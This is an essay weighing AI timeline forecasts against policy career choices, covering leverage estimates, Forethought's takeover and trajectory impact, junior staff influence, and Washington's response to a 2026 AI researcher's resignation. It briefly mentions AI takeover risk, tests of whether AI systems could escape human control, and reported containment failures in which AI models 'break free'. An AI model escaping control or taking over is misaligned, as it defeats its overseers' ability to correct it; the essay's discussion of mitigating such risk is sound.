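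Under Levin's multipliers, work before 2029 is worth nine times as much as work after 2036, which is near the top of Todd's range. But the agreement is weak evidence, because both figures are rough judgements by people who know each other's arguments. Lawsen accepted that the effect belonged in the model but replied that he had also left out several considerations on the other side. One was that a PhD removes the most junior years of a career and leaves the later ones in place. The same assumption made the master's degree worthwhile when influence grows over time.

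A first-year university student published a simpler model in 2026, with two possible futures and two strategies. A "sprint" into technical AI safety research produces 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium. Staying at university to build deeper skills produces nothing if timelines are short and 50 if they are medium. At even odds, staying has an expected impact of 25, compared with 3.5 for the sprint. Staying remains the better choice until the student is about 91% confident in short timelines, when the two strategies have roughly equal expected impact (5 × 0.91 + 2 × 0.09 ≈ 50 × 0.09).

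The student said the numbers were made up and encouraged readers to substitute their own. The 50 matters most. If the slower strategy produces only 10 units under medium timelines, sprinting becomes the better choice at 62% confidence, a level that many of the forecasters who updated in November would probably reach. The slower strategy also produces zero under short timelines in the model, which is too pessimistic for policy, because a student can write to officials or spend a summer working for a member of Congress.

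### Which inputs are guesses

All of these calculations are precise about numbers that nobody knows precisely.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15%, 25%, 20%, 40% | Greenblatt's judgement, given in conversation |
| Leverage multipliers | 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | Levin's adaptation of a survey on a slightly different question |
| Benefit of a master's | 40% a year until 2036 | Levin's illustration |
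| Influence of the analyst and the advocate | 1, 2, 4, 20 against a steady 4 | Illustration |
| Yearly chance of AI | 5% | Todd's assumption in 2022 |
| Growth in productivity | 30% a year, up to 100 times | Todd's assumption in 2022 |

The multipliers have the weakest basis of the figures Levin meant seriously. They come from the median answers to a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Levin wrote that they were quite possibly "totally wrong", but he thought the arguments for larger gaps between the periods were about as good as those for smaller ones. He didn't conclude that nobody should get a master's degree, and he wasn't even sure that people in AI safety were dividing their effort very differently from what his weights imply.

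Greenblatt's estimates of decision importance are better informed, but his views on AI have been changing quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, and described his guesses as unstable. He gave his figures for decision importance about two months later, before METR's report on Anthropic.

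That report is a reason to assign more of the importance to earlier years. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the company's rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues argue that an industry-wide pause or substantial slowdown is now extremely urgent, because AI companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and China could probably steal the recipe for training one. If they are right, a large share of the decisions that matter will fall in 2027 and 2028.

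Decision importance need not shift as far as the forecasts have. Greenblatt already placed much of it years after the automation of AI research, and a successful pause would push many decisions into the 2030s. But even a moderate shift changes the results. If the weights become 35% before 2029, 30% in 2029–32, 15% in 2033–36 and 20% later, the master's degree in Levin's original example loses by 63 to 80, even without counting leverage. The analyst at Commerce still beats the advocate on importance alone, by 5.55 to 4, but loses by 2.29 to 4 once Levin's multipliers are included.

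## Whether one person's work counts for more if AI comes soon

Greenblatt set out the arguments behind Levin's leverage multipliers in a comment on Ord's March essay. Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on short timelines.

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin summarized these arguments as neglectedness (the field is still small) and tractability (it is easier to aim work at a situation that is close). Greenblatt also expects AI to be more dangerous if it comes soon, and thinks most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater.

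### Neglectedness

The more people work on a problem, the less each extra person usually adds. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assuming that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of all the work done before the deadline. The benefit of an extra unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total. If the problem gets ten times as much work when AI comes late as when it comes soon, an extra year of work achieves a tenth as much in the late case.

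Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their median estimates, the late scenario would get 10 times as much work, and work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early one. Together, these give work on the early scenario 15 times the leverage. The researchers also thought early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, which reduces the overall advantage of work on the early scenario to a factor of about 3.

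His second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later. A person's leverage then depends on how much they add in proportion to the work already done. The median estimate was that the late scenario had received three times as much work as the early one, so work on the early scenario still has three times the leverage. But after multiplying by 0.22 to account for the lower probability of early AI, work on the late scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable. This model therefore favoured long timelines only because people in 2015 thought early AI was unlikely.

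The individual answers varied widely. In the first model, multiplying the lowest estimates of relevance and total work gives a leverage ratio of 0.7, and multiplying the highest gives 90.

Recent spending provides a rough check. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. If it continues at $1 billion a year, its total commitments since the start of 2024 will be about four times as large by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027, or about ten times as large if its giving grows by 20% a year. By the 1/x rule, an extra unit of work would count about 4 to 10 times as much if AI arrived at the end of 2027 as if it arrived at the end of 2035.

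That is more than Levin's multiplier of 3, but the calculation uses only one funder's money and leaves out governments, companies and most policy work. Spending is also an imperfect measure of work because, as Coefficient Giving points out, organisations need time to hire and expand. Much of the money committed in 2027 would produce nothing by the end of that year, so the short scenario is more neglected than it looks from spending alone.

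### Tractability and risk

If AI comes soon, policymakers probably already know which companies will build it, what techniques they will use and which politicians will be in charge. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a LessWrong discussion, adds that some people who worry about AI risk already work at those companies. If AI comes later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it, and outsiders would have less influence. But a government project could give officials more influence, which is a reason for someone planning a government career to value long timelines more.

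Knowing who is in charge doesn't help much if they won't listen. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation may see better prospects for policy on longer timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, no later administration will have had a chance to regulate it beforehand.

Greenblatt also claimed that work aimed at short timelines usually does little harm if AI comes late. Export controls on chips may be an exception. Ord thinks that by 2035 they may well have backfired, because they will have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. According to Ord, the White House considered this when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. The Commerce analyst could therefore do work that helps if AI arrives in 2028 but makes the situation in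 2035 worse.

Whether dangerous situations offer more leverage depends on how dangerous they are. Delaney points out that someone who thinks the overall risk is low should expect much of it to come from unusually short timelines, while someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may see a real chance of survival only if AI comes late. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases, a little extra work has an effect proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success without it. If *p* is 50% on short timelines and 90% on long ones, extra work achieves 2.8 times as much on short timelines. If *p* is 1% on short timelines and 40% on long ones, it achieves about 24 times as much on long timelines.

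### What longer timelines offer

The most detailed reply to these arguments is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) or 2045 (long). Taylor and MacAskill accept that short timelines are more neglected, but argue that longer ones leave time to invest money, train researchers and understand the problem better. They also expect AI to improve more gradually if it comes later, which might allow a long period when people can pay for human-level AI systems to work on safety.

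Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of the note, bases its growth rate on the effective altruism movement, whose people and money grew by roughly 10–25% a year between 2015 and 2021. At that rate, resources would grow 2- to 6-fold between 2027 and 2035. The calculation excludes $16.5 billion from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 showed that resources can also disappear. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments have recently grown much faster than 25% a year.

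This growth makes the whole field more capable, but it doesn't necessarily increase each member's impact. Under the 1/x rule, every new colleague reduces what one more person adds. The field's growth is a reason for an individual to favour longer timelines only if their own money or skills also grow, or if they contribute to it by recruiting and training others.

The note's more original argument is that preventing a disaster is worth more if the future it saves is better. It separates two kinds of impact:

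**takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of a future without takeover**

**trajectory impact = improvement in a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover**

A rule that makes companies test whether their AI systems could escape human control would mainly have takeover impact. A law that makes it harder to use AI to stage a coup would mainly have trajectory impact. Many policies have both, but the paper treats them separately for simplicity.

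To estimate the value of a future without takeover, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the probabilities of four conditions that they think a near-best future requires. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the conditions listed above it hold. The table gives Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
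| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, as published** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

On these figures, the future is worth about 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more than on long ones. (Taylor's four estimates for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, which would reduce the 90% to about 75%.) The future is worth less on short timelines mainly because the authors think a small group is more likely to seize power when AI improves suddenly. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% on short timelines and 10% on medium ones. The main problem with long timelines is that China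 has more time to catch up. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage on short timelines and 50% on long ones.

However, the first row of the table accounts for little of the gap between 2027 and 2035. The last two rows alone make the future 25% better for 2035 than for 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 47% better on MacAskill's. Taylor called the estimates in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the last row. They warned that short timelines could easily have come out best if they had done the exercise on a different day. They considered the numbers less important than the general point that the value of the future matters as well as the risk.

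Even if the numbers are right, their effect is modest compared with the effect neglectedness could have. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on medium timelines would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on short ones to do as much good. Applying this adjustment to Levin's multiplier of 3 for work before 2029 lowers it to between 2 and 2.3, which still makes the master's degree the worse choice in his original example.

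Forethought concludes that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away. It expects direct work to have the most leverage toward the shorter end of that range and funding toward the longer end, because skilled people would be scarcer than money if there were little time to train anyone. It finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well and can start immediately could reduce risk by more than the extra 30–50% on short timelines. It doesn't estimate how much more, so this part of its advice is a judgement.

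For trajectory impact, they favour timelines of more than 10 years, mainly because they think AI takeover is less likely if AI comes late. They couldn't tell whether people would find it easier or harder to improve the future by then. Their conclusion is therefore fragile, because a lower risk of takeover can only raise the value of this work so much. For example, if the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% on short timelines and 90% on long ones, work on a better future is worth 1.5 times as much on long timelines. The neglectedness of topics such as AI-assisted coups could easily outweigh that difference. Greenblatt was still most sympathetic to this counterargument, though he doubted that a large share of work should aim at better futures, or that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He was very uncertain about both.

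### A graduate, a specialist and a senior official

None of these multipliers accounts for changes in a person's own influence. If someone will have *k* times as much influence in 2035 as in 2027, short timelines offer them more leverage only if each unit of influence reduces takeover risk at least 1.3*k* to 1.5*k* times as much as it would on longer timelines. Like Forethought's analysis, this comparison leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

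For the new graduate at Commerce, whose influence quadruples by the mid-2030s in the earlier illustration, the threshold is 5 to 6. Levin's multiplier of 3 is below that, and the range of 4 to 10 suggested by Coefficient Giving's spending includes values below and above it. At the advocacy group, where influence stays constant, the threshold is only 1.3 to 1.5. The answer for the graduate therefore depends on whether the job provides influence now or later.

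Graduates of policy fellowships are also less scarce than workers in the field as a whole. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring needs, counts roughly 15–20 policy and governance fellowships within the AI safety community and gives a guess of several hundred graduates a year. Most programmes receive plenty of applications, but at least a few have left places empty, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements. A capable newcomer can still be useful, but the field's neglectedness probably adds less to their impact than Greenblatt's argument implies. Delaney likewise thinks junior people should give more weight to longer timelines because their influence is still rising steeply.

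A mid-career specialist has a stronger reason to focus on short timelines. The data in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* are thin, but they suggest a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who combine technical and policy skills. Nobody can train such people from scratch by the end of 2027. Grantmaking has a similar problem. A comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* quotes Julian Hazell, who works in AI philanthropy, as saying the job needs relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience.

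If the specialist's influence would grow by half by 2035, the threshold is about 2, which Levin's multiplier exceeds. But this applies to someone who already understands AI policy. A tax lawyer with 15 years in government may know how to get a regulation through an agency but still need a year to learn what an AI regulation should require, and that year would use up most of the short scenario.

The senior official has the most to gain from acting immediately. A career executive of 55 will probably have retired by 2035, and a political appointee may be out of office in January 2029. If their influence falls to a quarter of its present level by 2035, the threshold is below 0.4, so short timelines offer more leverage even if a unit of influence achieves only half as much as it would on long ones. Delaney recommends that people in key government roles focus on very short timelines even if their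 forecasts are the same as everyone else's.

Delaney tentatively suggests that people in general plan for the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That is around early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March forecast and roughly 2033 on Ord's. In July Ord gave similar advice about differences between people, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thought people who can achieve something now should continue, while those with a rare chance to rise to influence over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

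Better data on hiring could narrow some of these estimates. The most comprehensive public account of governance hiring that the talent review found is from 2023. If employers published how long junior and senior policy jobs stay vacant, and how good the second-best candidate was, a graduate could estimate what they would add by taking one of those jobs. Delaney also suggests measuring how much of the field's work is aimed at each timeline, which would test the neglectedness argument directly. Employer surveys can't measure the value of the future in 2045, but for most people deciding between two jobs, that uncertainty matters less than how soon each job would let them influence a decision.

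## What newcomers can influence in their first years

In the comparison of the two jobs, a new analyst at Commerce has an influence of 1 until the end of 2028, a quarter of the advocate's. Many defenders of policy careers would call that too low, because politicians and senior officials need people who understand AI, and those people are often junior.

### Why officials rely on junior specialists

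A senator may vote on taxes, farming and AI in the same week, and can't be an expert on all three. 80,000 Hours argues that politicians therefore rely on specialists to help set their priorities as well as to carry them out. Congress particularly needs them. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* notes that Congress has to write the laws itself, whereas civil servants develop more of the policy in a parliamentary system. It adds that members of Congress and their staff are rarely at the forefront of technology.

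Officials also have little time to learn. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, recalls in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that by the end of his first month he had five minutes at most for a typical question. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said job titles mattered less than he had expected. His colleagues wanted people in the room who could immediately say something useful about AI.

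The person who drafts a document also has influence, because they decide between conflicting requests from the agencies reviewing it. A senior official can overrule the drafter but won't have time to check every sentence. 80,000 Hours thinks that this sort of work, such as getting the details right and writing language that holds up, is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with ideas.

Much of newcomers' early influence is probably invisible to outsiders. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had more often helped by stopping unintentionally harmful policies than by making remarkably good things happen. An analyst could do that in the first year by spotting an unworkable definition in a draft export rule, and nobody outside the department would hear about it.

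The 80,000 Hours budget comparison is a poor guide to how much influence junior staff have. It gives $700,000 a year per federal employee, $4.6 million per employee in Washington and $142 million per senior official. (The article puts the discretionary budget at $1.2 trillion, but these figures imply about $1.7 trillion.) The 12,000 senior officials' shares add up to the entire budget, leaving nothing for anyone else. Superiors also limit what each official can do with the money, so 80,000 Hours treats the figures as upper bounds on average influence. But budgets miss some of what officials do, since an export rule can cost chipmakers billions without the government spending much.

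### Three faster routes

A policy fellowship can put someone in a congressional office within months. Sixteen fellows at TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, arrived in January, trained for three weeks and interviewed with offices in February and March (TechCongress, 2026). Fellows write memos and letters, do research and help run hearings. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson recalls preparing a committee witness and drafting legislation with offices from both parties. Federal agencies hire more slowly, but *The US AI policy landscape* notes that a fellowship can bypass many of the usual hurdles.

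Another route is to learn one narrow subject very well. After a year, a newcomer might know more about one part of AI policy than anyone else in the office. For example, the 2025 AI Action Plan recommended exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are. Ball, who led the drafting, told Statecraft that he wasn't technical enough to know what was feasible. An analyst at Commerce who spent 2027 finding out could be very useful to the people writing the chip rules, especially since Ball said that this White House tends to leave those rules to Commerce. A year is only a guess, and it is more realistic for a technical question than for learning to negotiate with other governments.

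Lateral entry, the route Paul Christiano took, skips junior government jobs, and some people combine it with a fellowship. Kiri Wagstaff (2026), an AI researcher who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, interviewed for a fellowship on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August. She made the move in about two weeks, after a much longer career that had qualified her for it.

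### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Ball's four months in the White House are the best-documented case. He had worked at think tanks for about ten years, mostly in management, before he began writing about AI full time in January 2024. After the November election he published a list of proposals for the next administration, and people joining it got in touch. Michael Kratsios, the incoming director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, later offered him a job, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, and the paperwork took several months.

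Ball started in mid-April 2025, MeriTalk reports. President Trump had ordered an AI plan within days of taking office, and Kratsios wanted Ball to lead the drafting. Ball wrote the first draft in about two weeks. By late April the text was roughly 75% the same as the final version, and he spent most of the remaining time getting agencies to agree to it. He usually sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, which meant fewer people could object to any one proposal. The White House released the plan on 23 July, and Ball left on 11 August.

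The plan has had a measurable effect. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations and checked the public record for each. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the other 33 could not be verified publicly. Most of the evidence was documents and programmes rather than finished projects. For example, the government's AI testing centre had published evaluations of several Chinese models, but there was no public sign of how agencies were using the evaluations.

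It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without Ball. The president had already asked for a plan, so someone else would have written one, and Ball says he was far from the only author. His contribution was probably to influence which proposals got in and how specific they were. That could still matter a lot, because agencies use the plan as a to-do list.

Ball's departure also shows how little someone can finish in a short stay. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself* that he left mainly because he might not be the best person to implement the plan. He told Wiblin that he had also worked on tightening the rules for how synthetic DNA companies screen orders. A year after the plan's release, the Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement for the old rules that included the enforcement the plan had called for.

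### Junior staff whose text reached a bill

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, Wagstaff recounts helping to research, draft and build support for the Consumers LEARN AI Act, a bill to improve public understanding of AI, while working for Senator Mark Kelly in 2023–24. She lists bill numbers from both chambers, which shows that members introduced versions in each. This is good evidence that a fellow can shape a bill in a year, though AI literacy is only distantly related to the decisions that would matter most if transformative AI arrived soon.

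Axios (2023) reports that Alan McQuinn had handled AI, among other subjects, for Democrats on the House science committee since 2019, and had helped draft and negotiate the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, both of which became law. He was therefore working on the text of a national AI law within about two years of taking on AI, although his committee post was not an entry-level job.

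A third case is more relevant to the Commerce offer but much less certain. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office had hosted a technology policy fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. For *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner asked the office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and the office didn't respond.

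### How far to discount these cases

People know about these cases because they produced results. TechCongress, which has an interest in presenting its fellows well, credits them with "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with forced labour, among other achievements. It has placed more than 130 fellows, and nobody has published a similar account of those whose memos changed nothing.

Only 2–3% of bills become law, according to a Senate fellow writing for IEEE-USA, an engineers' association. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks selected federal AI bills, listed only one as enacted by August. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024), in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*, say that year's defence bill contained the first AI provisions the 118th Congress had passed, and probably the last. Those provisions mostly required defence agencies to start pilot programmes and did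 little to regulate AI. A bill that a fellow works on for a year will therefore probably fail, though a memo or a question at a hearing can still have some effect.

Most of these people also had experience before they entered government. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, cites Ball as proof that a talented newcomer to AI can reach the highest levels of influence in as little as a year. But Ball got there about 11 years after his first think-tank job, roughly as long as the climb that critics who expect transformative AI soon consider too slow. It is unclear how much of that time he needed, since his earlier work wasn't mainly about AI. Ball told Statecraft that he had done most of the research for the plan before he joined, and he advises others to develop their ideas before they arrive because they won't have time afterwards. Five of the six fellows in Wagstaff's group had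 PhDs, so a 24-year-old with a bachelor's degree shouldn't expect the same jobs.

The most serious limit is that junior staff work towards someone else's goals. Ball describes a staffer's job as achieving the president's objectives, and Horizon says that host offices entirely determine what its fellows do. AI governance was one of Ball's main subjects, yet the Action Plan contains little about it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said this was because much of it needed new laws, which were outside the plan's scope, and because the administration wasn't very receptive at the time.

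Superiors can also ignore a document after approving it. A central aim of the plan was to get other countries to use American AI, but in June 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to a new Anthropic model, with about 90 minutes' notice according to Ball. He thinks that civil servants and junior political staff have followed the plan fairly well, while cabinet-level officials react to events without consulting it. Ball's own standing didn't last either, and by July a senior official was publicly attacking his views on regulation, as Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports.

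A newcomer can therefore expect the most influence where a superior wants something done but doesn't know how to do it. Even a skilled drafter who wants strict safety rules may achieve very little in an office that opposes such rules. They might do better to choose a less prestigious office that shares their aims.

### What early influence adds to the calculation

A junior role can be as valuable as the chance of a senior one even if it carries only a small fraction of the influence. On Kokotajlo's forecast from March 2026, a newcomer who needs ten years to become a senior official has a 2.4% chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives. A newcomer who is certain to get a useful junior role within two years has a 72% chance of getting it in time. The two prospects are equally valuable if the junior role carries a thirtieth of a senior official's influence (0.024/0.72). On Ord's longer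 timelines, it needs about a sixteenth. If only half of those who try get such a role, both fractions double.

By 80,000 Hours' figures, the average Washington employee controls about a thirty-first as much budget as a senior official, almost exactly the one-thirtieth needed to break even on Kokotajlo's forecast. But that average includes senior staff, and the method overstates what junior staff control. A typical junior job probably falls short of a thirtieth, though a job drafting the rules for advanced chips could well exceed it. The comparison ignores how long each role lasts.

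The comparison with the advocate also shifts if the Commerce analyst has an influence of 4 before 2029 instead of 1 and everything else stays the same, including the one in ten chance of reaching a senior post.

| Analyst's influence before 2029 | Payoff on importance alone | Payoff with leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.69 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 4.14 | 3.73 |
| Advocate, for comparison | 4 | 4 |

The government analyst job now scores slightly higher on importance alone and slightly lower once Levin's leverage multipliers are included. If the analyst's influence in 2029–32 is also 4 rather than 2, the job scores higher on both measures, by 4.64 to 4 on importance alone and 4.21 to 4 with the multipliers.

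An average of 4 is much less plausible if it depends on getting a job like Ball's. Suppose the analyst has a one in ten chance of spending four months before 2029 in such a job, and otherwise has an influence of 1. To bring the average up to 4, those four months would need about 180 times the influence of a new analyst. The person drafting a national strategy might have that much, but one in ten is far too optimistic for a new graduate. (This still leaves out any effect the text has after its author leaves.)

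The 24-year-old's chance of early influence therefore depends mostly on the ordinary work of the first two years. An analyst who helps write chip rules for a superior who wants them to work might reach an influence of 4 in that time. Someone who spends those years processing licence applications in the same department probably wouldn't.

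## Being in place when a crisis opens a policy window

An analyst who spends two years on chip rules might have more influence during three weeks of a crisis than during the rest of that time. This can happen when a policy window opens and a proposal that had no chance a few months earlier passes. The political scientist John Kingdon, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, thought a window opens when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the politics favour action. A crisis can draw attention to a problem and change the politics, but it leaves little time to develop a proposal from scratch.

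Policy windows vary in length. *The US AI policy landscape* notes that Congress passed meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the meat industry. President Bush ordered sanctions on terrorist organisations 12 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Kennedy handled the Cuban Missile Crisis in 13 days without a debate in Congress. A junior official has time to draft something useful in four months, but to contribute within 13 days they would probably need to be working already for someone involved in the decisions.

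If a person has most of their influence during a few weeks of crisis, how long they have served matters less in itself than whether they are close to the decision and know what to do.

### Steady careers and lumpy ones

An August 2026 forum essay on planning a policy career takes this idea furthest. In normal times, its author suggests, a person might earn about 2 "impact points" a year for 30 years or more, rising gently with seniority. The total is at least 60 and no single year matters much, so they can spend several early years on credentials. Close to superintelligence, the author expects impact to be much less even from year to year. A handful of windows may account for most of a career's impact, nobody can reliably predict when they will open, and earlier work may become obsolete faster than it accumulates.

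The author thinks AI will probably be able to fully automate AI research in around four years, with about a 10% chance within one year. On that view, a six-year PhD makes little sense.

The essay's main comparison is to March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It argues that the people who mattered most then were not necessarily the most credentialed epidemiologists. Some had spent years preparing plans that officials suddenly needed, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. 80,000 Hours draws a more cautious lesson from the pandemic, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. It warns that people who switch to a subject only after a window opens may be too late. Neither account names the people it describes, so it is hard to tell how often the unprepared succeeded.

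The essay advises people to prepare broadly, work near the places where policy windows open, and stay free to move. That means doing ordinary policy work now, such as drafting and building coalitions, while trying many small experiments and reconsidering the plan every few months. A pitch that officials ignored in March 2026 might succeed in August, so an old failure is weak evidence that the pitch would fail again. The author has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a top expert in a niche within 12 months, and recommends that readers study how those people did it without assuming they have the same strengths.

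Staying free to change jobs when a crisis comes has limited value for someone who wants to act from inside government. A person can start helping an advocacy group within days, but federal hiring and security clearances usually take months. Anyone who hopes to use a six-week policy window as an official therefore has to be in government before it opens.

### Who wrote the PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Viet Dinh, the assistant attorney general for legal policy, led the drafting at the Justice Department. He was 33, and the Senate had confirmed him less than four months before the attacks. Beryl Howell worked on the bill for Senator Patrick Leahy, the Democratic chairman of the Judiciary Committee, and had been on his staff since 1993.

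Less than four months in the job was evidently enough for Dinh, but he had far more experience than a 24-year-old analyst. He had clerked at the Supreme Court, worked for a Senate investigation and taught law at Georgetown, and his post was a senior political appointment. His case is good evidence that a long civil service career is unnecessary, but it gives little reason to think a junior official could do the same.

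Dinh's team could also draw on older work. The draft that the administration gave Congress about a week after the attacks included powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years and that Congress had refused to grant in the 1990s. The people who wrote those earlier proposals influenced the law even if they had since left.

Some people who were close to the decision had much less effect. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more moderate bill, but House leaders replaced it shortly before the vote with a text much closer to the Senate's. The committee's staff had worked on the right subject at the right time, but most of their changes were lost. An expiry date for some of the new surveillance powers survived in a weaker form.

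### Washington after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, warning that the companies racing to build more capable AI "are gambling with our lives", according to *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026). His post about it had over 115 million views by the next day, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly supported the warning within hours.

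In Congress, the attention mostly helped people who already had a proposal. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by then (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*), and the warnings revived several that had support from both parties (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representative Greg Casar had been questioning Anthropic about safety incidents since 10 August, according to his follow-up letter (Casar, 2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders then put forward a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

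| Who acted | Before the resignation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Had a bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems | Pressed congressional leaders for a vote |
| Representatives Lieu and Moran | Had a bill requiring a human-activated "kill switch" | Lieu promoted it and privately proposed a select committee on AI |
| Representatives Trahan and Obernolte | Had a comprehensive bill, the Frontier Act | Championed it |
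| Representative Casar | Had questioned Anthropic about three incidents | Proposed a ban on superintelligence with Senator Sanders |

Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were also backing a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk, according to The News International. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill the following week, so the bill was close to ready when Coxon's warning spread.

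None of this led to a quick law. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several proposals, but the politics were still unfavourable.

The executive branch moved faster. On 29 September, 15 days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leading AI companies. He soon announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its co-chair is Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel agency.

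*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Emil Michael at the Pentagon were wary of anything that might slow development. The task force has 120 days to do its work.

Coxon's resignation probably sped up work that was already under way. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) had described secret safety measures that the White House and companies were discussing. AI containment failures that summer and the approaching midterms also gave officials reasons to act, so it is unclear how much difference the resignation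 made.

Everyone Curi names is senior, and several hold jobs that aren't mainly about AI. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Bessent the Treasury and Kupor federal personnel policy. Long service in AI policy therefore didn't decide who took charge. Junior staff must have written many of the briefings, letters and revised bills, but their role that autumn is hard to see from outside.

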